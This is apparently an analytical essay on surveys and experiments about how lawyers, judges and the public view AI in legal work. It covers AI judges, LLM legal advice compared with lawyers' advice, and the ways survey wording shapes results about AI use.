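On correctness, 35 people scored the document with the human label higher, 7 scored the one with the AI label higher, and 33 scored them equally. On language, 43 scored the document with the human label higher, 6 scored the one with the AI label higher, and 26 scored them equally. Both results are very unlikely to be due to chance. The label affected correctness scores about as much as the choice of text, with the long document scoring 0.43 points higher overall than the short one.

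The AI label appears to have lowered the language scores of Harasta and colleagues' two texts by nearly the same amount, 0.53 and 0.59 points. They report a much larger drop for the long text than for the short one, but two of their scores appear to have been swapped. The averages they give for each text match the scores only if those two are switched back.

The evidence for practising lawyers is thinner than for the whole group. On correctness, 14 lawyers favoured the human label and 5 the AI label. If the label made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 6 times in 100. On language, the split was 18 to 4, which would occur less than once in 100. Lawyers seemed less affected by the label than students, but that difference could also be due to chance.

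The written comments fit the idea that the label changed what people noticed. One participant found the last paragraph of a supposedly AI-written text "artificial". But nobody complained that either document failed to meet the legal requirements, and 93% believed such documents could be fully automated. With an average rating of about 4 out of 5, the penalty was mild, and these participants would mostly have accepted the document and marked it down for style.

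Some of the penalty may be reasonable in ordinary work, because a lawyer who knows that LLMs invent cases and has no time to check every line has good reason to be more suspicious of their output. That reason is weaker for a one-page document with nothing to look up except one section of the civil code. The study's design may also have exaggerated the effect. Participants saw both labels side by side, in coloured type, and could easily guess that the researchers were interested in the difference. Giving each person a single document would have made the purpose less obvious.

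Lawyers' stated distrust is therefore an unreliable guide to how good they have found the tools, because some of it is a reaction to the AI label alone. It is even less reliable as a guide to whether they use them. The researchers did not ask whether participants used LLMs themselves, and someone who marks down another person's AI-written contract may be content to have ChatGPT draft their own.

The result does give lawyers a reason to keep quiet about such drafts. Harasta and colleagues warn that mandatory disclosure could bring transparency into conflict with fairness, particularly for people who rely on an LLM because they can't afford a lawyer. No judges took part, so it is unknown whether a judge would mark down these people's papers in the same way.

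## What does the public accept, and does it act accordingly?

People with a legal problem may have their case handled by a court that uses an LLM, or they may ask an LLM for advice themselves. Polls and experiments have mostly been about courts' use of LLMs, while many people have already asked LLMs for advice.

### What people want courts to use AI for

The National Center for State Courts (NCSC) polls American voters about their courts every year. For *State of the State Courts* (2024), it surveyed 1,000 registered voters online from 9 to 12 December 2024 and asked whether their state's courts should use AI for four tasks. Support was 71% for explaining legal jargon, 64% each for translating court documents and transcribing recordings of hearings, and 63% for answering common questions through a chatbot. LLMs are well suited to explaining jargon and answering questions, while older kinds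 of software can also translate and transcribe.

NCSC says in its summary that the public "overwhelmingly supports" AI for translation and simpler language. But respondents were first told that some court systems were considering AI to increase their efficiency, which gave them a reason to say yes. None of the four tasks involved the judge's own work, and the poll had no questions about AI that advises a judge or decides a case, so it provides little evidence of support for either use. The poll also covered only registered voters, which excluded non-citizens, who are probably among the people most in need of translated documents.

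Much of the support may come from a wish for more help of any kind. Only 27% of the voters thought courts gave people enough help to represent themselves, while 46% thought they did not, and 60% wanted to let trained people without a law degree handle simple legal matters. Among those who had represented themselves in court, 77% wanted AI to explain legal jargon, 6 points more than in the whole sample.

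NCSC's president, Elizabeth Clement, told a meeting of court managers in 2026 that "we know the public is skeptical" about AI, according to the State Justice Institute's *NCSC's National Leadership on AI in the Courts Draws Major Media Attention* (2026). This fits the poll if people distrust AI in general but like particular uses of it. People also use AI while distrusting it. In a Pew Research Center survey from February 2026, 49% of U.S. adults said they used chatbots (*About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots*, 2026) and 40% said AI would make society worse (The Next Web, 2026).

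Support falls when AI gives advice on a person's own case. YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026) surveyed 1,082 American citizens in April 2026 on which uses of AI they found acceptable. Personalised legal advice was acceptable to 27% and unacceptable to 45%. Financial advice was more widely accepted (39% acceptable, 34% unacceptable). Medical information, even without a diagnosis, was acceptable to 27% and unacceptable to 54%.

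Polls about AI judges give conflicting results. The transcription company Rev reports in its *Survey* that 53% of Americans saw concrete benefits from AI in the justice system, but wanted it for operational work and not for judging. The Harris Poll's *Americans' Verdict* reports that nearly half of Americans would prefer an AI judge to a human one if they were in court. In the same poll, eight in ten thought the court system was biased, so some of the people who chose the AI judge may have been expressing their opinion of the courts more than of AI.

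### When an algorithm replaces the judge

Experiments can separate these opinions by changing who makes the decision while keeping the rest of the case the same. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) reports two such experiments, run in September 2020 and March 2021 with samples matched to the American population by age, gender, race and politics. Each participant read about a man who always lost. In the first experiment, he failed to get a refund for a $2,500 camera, was refused bail, or received the maximum sentence for manslaughter. The decision came from either a human or an algorithm that used "advanced statistical and machine learning techniques". Both experiments took place more than a year before ChatGPT was released, and the algorithm was not an LLM.

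The 1,710 participants in the first experiment rated the procedure 0.47 points less fair, on a scale from 1 to 7, when the algorithm decided than when a human did. In the second experiment, which had 5,086 participants and covered only bail, the difference was 0.58 points. Based on the published figures, these gaps are about a quarter and a third of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how much individual ratings vary. Many participants must therefore have rated the algorithm higher than others rated the human.

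The type of case affected ratings more than the type of judge did. In the first experiment, the average rating was about 3.6 for a human arbitrator who refused the refund and 4.4 for an algorithm that imposed the manslaughter sentence. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may distrust private arbitration whoever conducts it.

They also conclude that the gap between human and algorithm was about the same in all three cases. It was 0.35 points for the refund, 0.41 for bail and 0.56 for the sentence, and chance could explain the differences. But the increase of 0.20 points from refund to sentence has a margin of error of about 0.45, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect of higher stakes. According to the review in *Algorithms in the court*, some earlier studies outside the courts found that the perceived fairness of algorithms depends on the task. The British judges who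 would let AI settle a £500 dispute but not send anyone to prison also expected the stakes to matter.

Chen and colleagues also varied whether John had a hearing and whether anyone could trace how the decision was made. In the bail experiment, a hearing raised fairness ratings by 0.29 points and a traceable decision by 0.30. Together these roughly equal the 0.58-point drop in ratings when an algorithm decided instead of a human judge. Participants rated an algorithm that offered both about as fair as a human judge who offered neither. They rated a human judge who offered both as fairer than the algorithm, so the result supports algorithms mainly where people now get no hearing.

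Participants also rated how accurate the judge was, how thoroughly it considered the facts, how well it understood John, and whether John felt he had a chance to speak. The researchers then used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the fairness gap each of these beliefs explained. Perceived accuracy accounted for 29%, thoroughness for 27%, understanding for 12% and the chance to speak for 2%. The researchers infer that the gap could shrink or reverse as algorithms prove more accurate.

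The evidence for that inference is weaker than the evidence for the gap. Participants rated fairness before giving their reasons, so some may have disliked the algorithm and then rated its accuracy lower to match. They had also read in the story that the human and the algorithm were both highly accurate. Those who still thought the algorithm was less accurate did not believe the researchers, and they might not believe a court's statistics either.

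### When the judge uses AI

Courts are much more likely to give a judge an AI tool than to replace the judge with one. Fine, Berthelot and Marsh (2025) tested public reactions to both in *Public Perceptions of Judges' Use of AI Tools in Courtroom Decision-Making*. They recruited 1,800 Americans, with equal numbers of Black, Hispanic and White participants, through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Half read about a bail decision and half about a sentencing decision. The judge relied on expertise alone, on expertise and an AI tool, or fully on the tool. The study did not specify an LLM, though some participants may have pictured ChatGPT. Its discussion of bail and sentencing is mostly about programs that predict reoffending from past data.

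| Average score | Expertise alone | Expertise and AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness of procedure (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.35 | 3.21 |
| Legitimacy (1 to 5) | 3.32 | 3.24 | 3.14 |
| Words chosen to describe the decision | 7.20 | 5.59 | 1.41 |

For the last row, participants chose words from a list, with each positive word counted as +1 and each negative word as −1. The judge who used both expertise and AI scored about 0.2 standard deviations lower on fairness and legitimacy than the judge who used expertise alone, and the judge who relied fully on AI scored about 0.4 lower.

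The fairness scale probably understates how much participants minded. Only one of its four questions was about the judge in the story. The other three were about judges in general, and reading about one judge is unlikely to change those answers much. If they did not change at all, the 0.23-point difference between expertise alone and AI alone came entirely from the question about the judge in the story, where the difference would be 0.92 points. This would help explain why the gap is so much larger in the choice of words.

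Two newer studies found that using AI did not make human judges seem less fair. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, asked 7,651 people about sentencing, bail and arbitration. A human judge who consulted an algorithm's recommendation but made the final decision was rated as fair as one who decided without it. In *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, by Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026), participants rated decisions by AI judges as less fair, but saw decisions by a human and an AI together much as they saw human ones.

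Differences between the stories may explain the disagreement. In Fine and colleagues' story, the judge "references an AI tool but also takes into account their expertise", which could sound as if the tool comes first. In the 2026 follow-up, the judge has final authority. In all three studies, though, people objected much less when a human judge was involved.

How thoroughly the judge reviewed the case seems to have mattered little. NJB's *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap* describes a design in which some participants read about a judge who reviewed the case thoroughly and others about one who reviewed it briefly. Even minimal review removed the fairness gap. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues warn of "human-washing", where a court makes a flawed algorithm acceptable by having a person sign off on its results. A court could do this to win public approval with the least effort.

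### Differences by race

Fine and colleagues write in their summary that Black participants saw AI-assisted decisions as fairer than White and Hispanic participants did. Their tables support this only in part. These are the average fairness scores:

| | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bail, expertise alone | 3.48 | 3.36 | 3.38 |
| Bail, expertise and AI | 3.36 | 3.33 | 3.38 |
| Bail, AI alone | 3.09 | 3.21 | 3.15 |
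| Sentence, expertise alone | 3.59 | 3.44 | 3.41 |
| Sentence, expertise and AI | 3.32 | 3.37 | 3.37 |
| Sentence, AI alone | 3.49 | 3.09 | 3.21 |

Black participants gave higher scores overall, including to judges who used no AI. They were clearly more favourable to AI only when judges relied on it alone for sentencing, which they scored 0.28 points higher than White participants did and 0.40 higher than Hispanic participants did. With about 100 people in each group being compared, the margin of error for these differences is about 0.16. For bail decisions that relied on AI alone, Black participants gave the lowest score of the three groups.

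Fine and colleagues suggest that Black participants may see AI as a limit on biased judges. That would explain the high score for sentencing by AI alone, but not why the same group preferred a judge with no AI to one who combined the two, or why AI scored so low on bail. In the 2026 follow-up, adding a human judge closed the fairness gap completely among White and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. Neither study shows that Black Americans in general welcome judges who use AI.

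In every group, participants' own trust in AI rose with the trust they thought judges had in it, and it rose more steeply among Black participants. Black participants trusted AI less than White participants when both believed that judges trusted it very little, and more when both believed that judges trusted it a lot. Fine and colleagues take this to mean that a judge's endorsement could raise public trust. But they did not vary judges' views, and people who already trust AI may assume that judges do too.

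### Advice from an LLM and from lawyers

In all these experiments, AI either replaced or assisted a judge. Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024) instead tested LLMs as legal advisers in *Objection Overruled!*, which reports three experiments with people living in the UK. They wrote 18 short legal problems about traffic, planning and property, based on questions people had asked online. GPT-4o, then OpenAI's newest model, answered each problem, as did a lawyer specialising in that area.

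In the first experiment, 100 people each read nine answers from the LLM and nine from lawyers. All knew the answers came from both sources, but only half saw labels identifying the source of each answer. They rated from 1 to 9 how much they agreed that they would feel confident acting on the advice. A second experiment repeated the version without labels with 78 new people.

| Average confidence in acting on the advice | LLM | Lawyers | Difference |
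|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, no labels | 7.23 | 6.74 | 0.49 |
| Second experiment, no labels | 7.08 | 6.82 | 0.26 |
| First experiment, labels | 7.42 | 7.30 | 0.12 |

In both experiments, people who were not told the source of the advice were more confident in the LLM's advice than in the lawyers'. The effect size, which is the average difference divided by how much it varied between participants, was 0.55 in the first experiment and 0.37 in the second. People who were told the source did not favour the LLM, and the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The lawyers' lead could be at most about 0.1 points on the 9-point scale.

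In the third experiment, 110 other people guessed who had written each answer. Given one answer from a lawyer and one from the LLM, the average participant would rank them correctly 59% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. The people who preferred the LLM's advice did not do this task. They did not know where the advice came from, and most could probably have done little more than guess. The paper's subtitle, which says that lay people "can Distinguish" LLMs from lawyers but "still Favour" the LLM's advice, suggests instead that they recognised the advice and chose it anyway.

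Labels seem to have raised confidence in the lawyers' advice more than in the LLM's. Confidence was 0.56 points higher with labels for the lawyers' advice and 0.19 points higher for the LLM's. In the Czech experiment, by contrast, lawyers and law students gave lower ratings to a document labelled as AI-written. Lay readers may care less about the source than lawyers do. But the British evidence that labels changed the preference is weak, since the data were only about 1.6 times as likely if labels had an effect as if they had none.

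It is also unclear why people preferred the LLM's answers. These were shorter (124 words on average against 170) but used more complex language, which some readers may have taken for expertise. The researchers did not check whether the advice was right. In one example, a council had told a man to build a plain timber fence. The lawyer explained that a fence within the legal height limits needs no planning permission, whatever its colour, except in places such as conservation areas. GPT-4o advised him to comply with the council. A reader without legal training could easily find GPT-4o's answer more reassuring.

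### Confidence and behaviour

Participants said whether they would act on advice about an imaginary fence, but they had no dispute of their own and could not lose money or a home by trusting the wrong answer. They earned £9 an hour and did not have to pay the lawyer or wait for a reply. The lawyers in the study sometimes took days or weeks to respond, while the LLM answered almost at once. In real disputes, price and speed would probably make people favour the LLM more than participants did, though fear of a harmful mistake would work against this.

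The rating is also hard to interpret because, in each of the three examples the paper prints in full, GPT-4o's answer included a suggestion to get help from a solicitor, another legal professional or a housing charity. Someone who felt confident acting on that advice might have been planning to see a lawyer.

Surveys of people with actual legal problems are better evidence. From December 2025 to January 2026, the British law reform charity JUSTICE and the Administrative Fairness Lab surveyed 3,287 people in the UK through Prolific, with quotas for age, gender and ethnicity. JUSTICE's *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs* (2026) reports that 1,428 of them had been in a legal dispute in the previous two years, and that 233 of those (16.3%) had used a chatbot for help, information or advice about it.

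Young people were the most likely to use AI for legal problems, at 26% of those aged 18 to 24 compared with 10% of those aged 55 to 64, according to the legal news site Legal Futures. People most often asked about their rights and options. Many also used a chatbot to improve their own writing, and some of those texts may end up in court files. Most of the problems were ones legal aid does not cover, such as housing, employment, debt and consumer disputes, according to JUSTICE's *One in six people with a legal problem turning to AI* (2026).

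The 16.3% could be too high, because people who answer surveys on Prolific spend time online and probably use chatbots more than others of the same age. But some of the disputes dated from early 2024, when fewer people used chatbots, so the share is probably higher for disputes that start today.

The transcription company Rev gives a much larger figure. Hollenbeck (2026), in *Survey*, reports that 65% of Americans had turned to a chatbot for legal help by January 2026. This is hard to believe of Americans as a whole, because a month later only 49% told Pew that they used chatbots for anything. Pew's figure may leave out people who had tried a chatbot and stopped, but there would have to be a great many of them to explain the gap. More likely, Rev's respondents used AI far more than the average American.

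Intentions also exceed current use. In an earlier British study that Schneiders and colleagues cite, 45% of participants said they were likely to ask an LLM for legal advice in future, nearly three times JUSTICE's 16.3%. The share ranged from 25% for civil disputes to 58% for tenancy law. The difference suggests that a survey of intentions is a poor estimate of current use. It doesn't show that people failed to do what they intended, because the two figures describe different people and the first is about a future in which chatbots may be better and more familiar.

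In the United States, by contrast, a majority in the YouGov poll objected to AI giving even general medical information, yet The Next Web reports that 20% of chatbot users in the Pew survey had used one for medical advice. Many of these users may not be among those who object. But someone can also think that AI companies should not offer such advice to everyone and still ask for it themselves.

### An adviser but not a judge

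None of these studies asked the same people about AI as both a legal adviser and a judge, so nobody knows how many would ask ChatGPT how to fight an eviction but be outraged if it decided the case. The main experiments on judges also described statistical algorithms or an unspecified "AI tool", while the advice experiments used GPT-4o. Some of the apparent conflict between these attitudes could come from people having different technologies in mind.

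People who reject AI judges but take legal advice from chatbots are arguably inconsistent. If they reject AI judges because they doubt that AI is accurate, as Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia's analysis suggests, they should doubt its advice as well, since a chatbot that gets housing law wrong will do so in either role. Bad advice can also be harder to correct, because a party can appeal against a judgment but may never learn that a chatbot's mistake led them to give up a good claim.

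People who think human judges are biased have a further reason to consider AI judges. *Bias in adjudication and the promise of AI* sets out the argument that AI could replace biased human decisions with more accurate and consistent ones, but warns that it may make the procedure less fair. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh, quoted by Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, argues that AI judges need only be as fair as human ones. Someone who accepts an imperfect AI adviser because lawyers are also imperfect would have to explain why the same comparison doesn't apply to judges.

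One answer is that people can reasonably demand more of a decision-maker they cannot refuse. They can ignore a chatbot's advice, check it or ask someone else, and they take the risk by choice, but a judge can take away their home or liberty whether they trust the judge or not.

The alternatives differ too. For many of the disputes in JUSTICE's survey, the realistic alternative to a chatbot is no advice at all, because legal aid doesn't cover the problem and a lawyer would cost too much. The alternative to an AI judge is usually a human judge, whom the state already provides. Someone who believes a tool is right 80% of the time could therefore find it worth using for advice but unacceptable as a judge. This argument is weaker where people wait years for a human decision.

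A third answer concerns the purpose of courts. The legal philosopher Lon Fuller defined adjudication by the affected person's right to present evidence and reasoned arguments for a decision in their favour. Jeremy Waldron, another legal philosopher, adds that legal procedure respects people by treating them as having their own view of how the law applies to them. If a machine cannot respond to reasons, a hearing before it is meaningless, however accurate the result. An adviser has no duty to respond to the parties' reasons and only needs to be useful.

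Participants in Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia's study did not seem to share this view, since a hearing before an algorithm raised their fairness ratings about as much as a hearing before a human did. But Fuller's argument is about what a hearing is, and people can be wrong about whether anyone is listening. That question is harder for LLMs than for the algorithms of 2020, because LLMs can answer an argument point by point. Fairness ratings cannot settle the philosophical dispute over whether doing so amounts to responding to reasons.

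The differences in power and in the alternatives make it reasonable to accept AI as an adviser but not as a judge, at least in serious cases. They don't justify believing that AI is reliable as an adviser but unreliable as a judge on the same point of law. In the 2026 follow-up, people rejected an algorithm that decides alone but accepted one whose recommendation a judge barely reads. That is also hard to defend, because the defendant gets nearly the same decision either way if the judge almost never changes the recommendation.

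## How much does the wording of a question change the answer?

Jaitley and colleagues asked federal judges about AI use twice in the same survey and got different results. Early in the survey, they named twelve tools, from ChatGPT to Westlaw's AI research, and asked how often the judge used each one at work. 38.4% of judges chose "never" for all twelve. Soon afterwards, they listed tasks such as legal research and drafting, and 50.9% ticked "I don't use AI in my work".

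Fifteen judges reported using at least one of the listed AI tools, then ticked that they did not use AI when shown a list of tasks. Seven of them had said they used the tools rarely, five monthly and three weekly. Since 62% of federal judges use AI according to the list of tools and 49% according to the list of tasks, the answer to whether most of them use it depends on the question. Leaving out the three weekly users who gave conflicting answers lowers the share who use AI at least weekly only from 22% to 20%.

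### Why the answers conflict

Jaitley and colleagues think the judges may have overlooked something or may use AI so seldom that they discounted it. The conflict was more common among judges who used AI less often, which fits the second explanation. It affected 7 of the 22 judges who used AI rarely (32%), 5 of the 22 monthly users (23%), 3 of the 19 weekly users (16%) and none of the six daily users. But people do not forget a weekly habit within a minute or two, so there must be other reasons as well.

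A list of names helps people remember. Kalton and Schuman (1982) review several decades of research in *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* and report that people mention more activity when given such a list. A judge who had tried Gemini twice might recall it on seeing the name but not on seeing the words "legal research".

The list also specified what counted as AI, whereas the question about tasks left judges to decide. Someone who uses Westlaw's AI feature may think of it simply as Westlaw. One judge asked whether text prediction counted. Jaitley and colleagues acknowledge that, without a definition, some judges may have included spellcheckers and others may have left out AI built into research software. The published results don't show which tools the fifteen judges had reported. If most had named only Westlaw's, this explanation would be the most likely.

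The word "work" is just as open to interpretation. One judge described using ChatGPT to understand the technology and added, "I do not use it in my work." Another had used it to draft an outline for a lawyers' training course but never on a case. Both could reasonably answer yes to the first question, about using ChatGPT, and no to the second, about using AI in their work.

A definition would have helped only if the judges had followed it. Kalton and Schuman describe a check on the 1966 sample census of England and Wales, in which one householder in six gave the wrong number of rooms. The checkers thought people knew how many rooms they had by their own definition and ignored the official one. A list of products is harder to ignore, but it misses the use of any product left off it.

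The same survey's question about chambers policy has a similar problem. On that question, 17.6% of judges chose "discouraged but not formally prohibited". One of these judges allowed AI for research if staff checked the sources, another wrote that it was "absolutely not used" for research or drafting, and a third allowed it with special permission. Jaitley and colleagues now think "prohibited but no formal policy" would have been clearer. If the judges understood the option that way, 38% of those surveyed prohibit AI in chambers, not 20%. If they meant that they had no official policy, 42% of those surveyed have none, not 24%.

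### What counts as using AI

Changing "ever" to "weekly" cuts the share of federal judges who use AI from 62% to 22%, a bigger difference than most changes of wording produce. But a frequency means little unless respondents know what counts as use. Pew Research Center (2025) asked Americans in June 2025 how often they "interact with" AI, and about 63% answered several times a week or more. Eight months later, only 49% told Pew that they used chatbots at all. The first figure is higher, even though it includes only frequent users, because people can interact with AI without using a chatbot, for example by following a film recommendation.

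For organisations, the clearest example comes from the US Census Bureau's survey of businesses, which used to ask whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services". Goldschlag, writing for the Economic Innovation Group, a research organisation, reports that the share answering yes rose from 4.6% at the start of 2024 to 10% in September 2025. In November 2025 the Bureau began asking about AI "in any business function" instead. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) gives a share of 17% to 20% for the following six months. If the share had kept growing at the earlier rate, about a quarter of a percentage point a month, the old question would have given about 11% in December. The new wording therefore probably added at least 6 percentage points, unless businesses took up AI much faster that autumn.

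Attitudes also depend on what people picture when they hear "AI". In 2025 the polling company Ipsos found Americans almost evenly divided on whether products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, while Pew found far more people concerned than excited about AI in daily life. *What Do People Really Think About AI?* describes a repeat of one of these polls with 500 American adults, followed by interviews about what they had in mind. It concludes that people were judging different kinds of AI. Similarly, a lawyer asked about "AI in the courts" might think of a transcription program or a machine that passes sentence.

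### Unsure, neutral or made to choose

In its 2026 survey of state courts, the Thomson Reuters Institute asked respondents which of two statements they agreed with more. It reports that 56% thought AI would help state courts and 44% thought it would hurt them. The shares add up to 100%, so the published result has no undecided category, even though about a third of respondents said they were not at all knowledgeable about AI.

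With 116 respondents, the split was about 65 to 51. Even in a random sample, the margin of error would be 9 percentage points, so the result doesn't show that a majority of court staff expect AI to help. It also cannot show how firmly respondents held the view they chose.

State-court staff look 12 points more favourable than the federal judges, of whom 43.5% were optimistic, largely because the staff had to take a side. The judges could choose "neutral", and 15% did. Among the 92 judges who took a side, 51% were optimistic, which leaves a difference of 5 points. That could easily be due to chance or to the difference between the questions.

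People can also leave out the neutral answers when they quote a poll. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review of AI polls, gives the example of a British government survey in which 28% thought AI had more risks than benefits, 14% thought the opposite, and 43% thought the risks and benefits were equal. Quoted alone, the first two figures suggest that pessimists outnumber optimists two to one, but they omit the most common answer.

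The June 2025 Pew survey also let respondents say they were equally concerned and excited about AI, and 38% did. Half were more concerned than excited, and 10% were more excited than concerned. If Pew had made the 38% choose a side, the excited share could have been anywhere from 10% to 48%.

### Which task the question names

Federal judges were about seventeen times as likely to report using AI for legal research (30%) as for making decisions (1.8%). The figures also depend on how researchers group the tasks. When Jaitley and colleagues combined reviewing, summarising and analysing documents with preparing timelines, the total was 31.8%, slightly above research. Their "decision making" group totalled 10.9%, six times the share who used AI to make decisions, mainly because it included preparing questions for a hearing. A headline based on that group, saying that one federal judge in nine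 uses AI for decision-making, would be badly misleading.

Attitudes also vary by task. In the Thomson Reuters surveys, many lawyers favoured using generative AI for their work, but nearly all objected to it representing clients in court.

*Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment that can directly compare the effect of the task with the effect of the name. The researchers randomly assigned each of 397 people, mostly in Britain, one of ten terms, such as "artificial intelligence", "algorithm" or "computer program". Each person then rated how well the thing described would do thirteen tasks, from 1 (worse than a human) to 5 (better than a human).

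The average rating was about 3.8 for predicting the weather, 2.55 for predicting whether a criminal would reoffend and 1.9 for diagnosing mental illness. The highest-rated and lowest-rated tasks differed by 1.84 points, while the highest-rated and lowest-rated terms differed by only 0.18, which could be due to chance. Langer and colleagues warn that the comparison with a human may have hidden some of the effect of the term, because people may have thought of everything on the list simply as "not a human". Even so, specifying the task in a survey matters much more than choosing between "AI" and "algorithm".

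### What split-sample experiments found

Most of the comparisons so far are not experiments. The surveys differ in respondents and dates as well as wording, and even the federal judges all answered their two questions in the same order. In a split-sample experiment, researchers give one wording to a random half of the respondents and another to the rest, so any difference too large to be chance comes from the wording.

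In the best-known example, from 1941, Donald Rugg asked one group of Americans whether the government should "allow" public speeches against democracy and another group whether it should "forbid" them. Anyone who would not forbid the speeches should be willing to allow them, but the share who answered no to "forbid" was 21 percentage points higher than the share who answered yes to "allow", according to *Positive, negative, and bipolar questions* (Kamoen, Holleman and van den Bergh, 2013). Many researchers, including Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser, have repeated the experiment. The average effect is large, but it varies a great deal between questions and sometimes goes the other way.

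Holleman (2006), in *The meanings of 'yes' and 'no'*, concludes that asking whether something should be forbidden or allowed affects how people translate their attitudes into answers, but doesn't change the attitudes themselves. Most judges in a survey might therefore say no to forbidding judges to use ChatGPT even if they would not say yes to allowing it, so it would be a mistake to read their noes as acceptance.

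Schuman and Presser also tested the effect of letting people say they have no opinion. Kalton and Schuman report that 30% of respondents gave an opinion when asked about two proposed laws that hardly anyone could have heard of, but 10% or fewer did when offered an explicit "no opinion" option. Asking first whether the person has an opinion at all is a stronger method. It typically raised the share of "don't know" answers by 20 to 25 points, less on very familiar topics and more on unfamiliar ones.

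When the researchers excluded "don't know" answers, the balance between the two sides usually stayed about the same, so excluding them allows a fairer comparison of surveys with different answer options. In the November 2023 court survey, about 21% of people with an opinion thought generative AI should be used, compared with 68% at law firms in March 2023. The contrast between courts and firms therefore doesn't depend on how many people chose "unsure".

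Agreement bias is the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. Schuman and Presser asked one group whether they agreed that individuals were more to blame than social conditions for crime, and asked another group about the reverse statement. The share blaming individuals was 59.6% when that meant agreeing and 43.2% when it meant disagreeing, a difference of 16 points.

*Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias* describes more recent experiments by Hill and Roberts (2023), in which the tendency to agree with statements raised estimates of how many people hold some conspiracy beliefs by more than 50%. The effect was largest among groups that included younger people and the least educated, so it may be smaller among judges and lawyers. It is still a reason to be careful with questions like New Jersey's, which asked lawyers how far they agreed that generative AI "should be used"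 in legal practice.

Here are the main effects in these experiments:

| Change to the question | Effect, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| "Forbid" instead of "allow" (Rugg) | 21 more opposed to a ban than in favour of allowing |
| Asking first whether people have an opinion | 20 to 25 more "don't know" |
| Offering a middle option | 10 to 20 more neutral answers in one set of experiments, 15 to 49 in another |
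| Reversing a statement people agree or disagree with | 16 |
| Starting a question about income at the top instead of the bottom | 26 more with an income of $15,000 or above |

The last row shows that wording can change the answers even to a factual question, in this case about family income. Interviewers asked one group whether their income was more than $5,000, then $7,500, and so on until the person said no. With another group, they started at $25,000 and worked down until the person said yes. The share who reported at least $15,000 was 37.5% in the first group and 63.7% in the second. Questions about how often lawyers use ChatGPT may have a similar problem, because few lawyers keep count and the answer options may suggest what is normal.

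Giving people a list of answers also changes what they say. When Schuman and Presser asked people what they most wanted in a job and showed them five answers, 59% chose important work that gave a feeling of accomplishment. When people answered in their own words, 21% gave a comparable answer, and nearly 60% of their answers fell outside the five options.

Wording effects of 15 to 25 points are too small to explain the 48-point gap between acceptance and use at law firms in March 2023. But they are about as large as the 21-point gap in autumn 2025, so the exact size of that later gap means little. Comparisons over time are more reliable when the wording stays the same, assuming it distorts the answers equally in both years. That may not hold here, because the share of "don't know" answers depends on how familiar the topic is, and LLMs have become much more familiar since 2023.

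### Experiments on questions about AI

Wording experiments on AI mostly find smaller effects. In April 2023, YouGov (2023) told 20,810 American adults that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, citing "profound risks to society and humanity". It then asked whether they supported a pause, and 69% did.

YouGov ran a second poll that month to test whether the introduction pushed people towards yes. Support was 58% with no introduction, 61% with the supporters' case and 60% with the case on both sides. The supportive introduction therefore added about 3 points, but support differed by 8 points between the two polls when both used that introduction. This suggests that who answered, or when, mattered more than the wording.

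Changing the name for the technology sometimes changes people's answers. In a second experiment by Langer and colleagues, 622 people read about a decision by a manager or by a system with one of six names. The decision either assigned maintenance work to an employee or evaluated the employee's performance. Overall, people rated the decision as fairer, and trusted it more, when it came from an "algorithm" or a "sophisticated statistical model" than when it came from "artificial intelligence". The name made no difference on a longer set of questions about the fairness of the procedure.

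In the experiments on judges, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia described an algorithm that used statistical techniques, while Fine and colleagues described an "AI tool". Some of the difference between their results could come from the wording.

Langer and colleagues also conclude that the name a study uses could affect whether it confirms earlier research. For assigning work, people trusted "artificial intelligence" significantly less than a human manager, but they did not trust a "computer program" significantly less. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because only about 45 people saw each name, so chance could easily make one comparison statistically significant and leave another just short of it.

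Even an abbreviation can change the answer. In a survey by the American research company Barna (*Here’s What Happens When You Explain Artificial Intelligence to U.S. Adults*), 31% of respondents strongly agreed that they understood "artificial intelligence", 7 points more than for "AI". After respondents read a short explanation of the technology, the share who called it "concerning" fell from 51% to 42%. The same people answered both times, so some may have changed their answer because they guessed that the explanation was meant to reassure them.

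Describing AI in human terms appears to affect people's views less than many critics fear. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave 718 Americans seven or eight pages about LLMs or recommendation systems. Half read that the systems "think" and "make decisions", and the others read the same content in more mechanical terms. The researchers compared participants' views before and after reading, on matters such as job losses and human control, and found that the wording had little or no effect. Another 97 people read articles warning of catastrophic risks from AI, and their views changed substantially.

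That last group shows that the method could detect a change. It also suggests that new information about AI changes opinions more than describing AI differently does. The study tested reading material, not survey questions, but a questionnaire's introduction is also reading material, only shorter. An introduction that mentions hallucinated citations would probably change lawyers' answers more than the choice between "AI" and "LLM" would.

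### Four questions for the same person

A survey could avoid many of these problems by asking about acceptance and use in the same terms. For example, a survey of judges and lawyers in early December 2026 could ask about both for the same task, summarising documents from public court files with ChatGPT, over the same four weeks.

| Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| 1. From Monday 2 November to Sunday 29 November, on how many days did you summarise a document from a public court file? | A number from 0 to 28 |
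| 2. On how many of those days did you use ChatGPT for this, on any device? | A number from 0 to 28 |
| 3. Whether or not you used it, was it acceptable or unacceptable for you to use ChatGPT for those summaries? | Acceptable; unacceptable; no opinion |
| 4. During those four weeks, did the rules of your court or firm allow you to use ChatGPT for those summaries? | Yes; no; there was no rule; I don't know |

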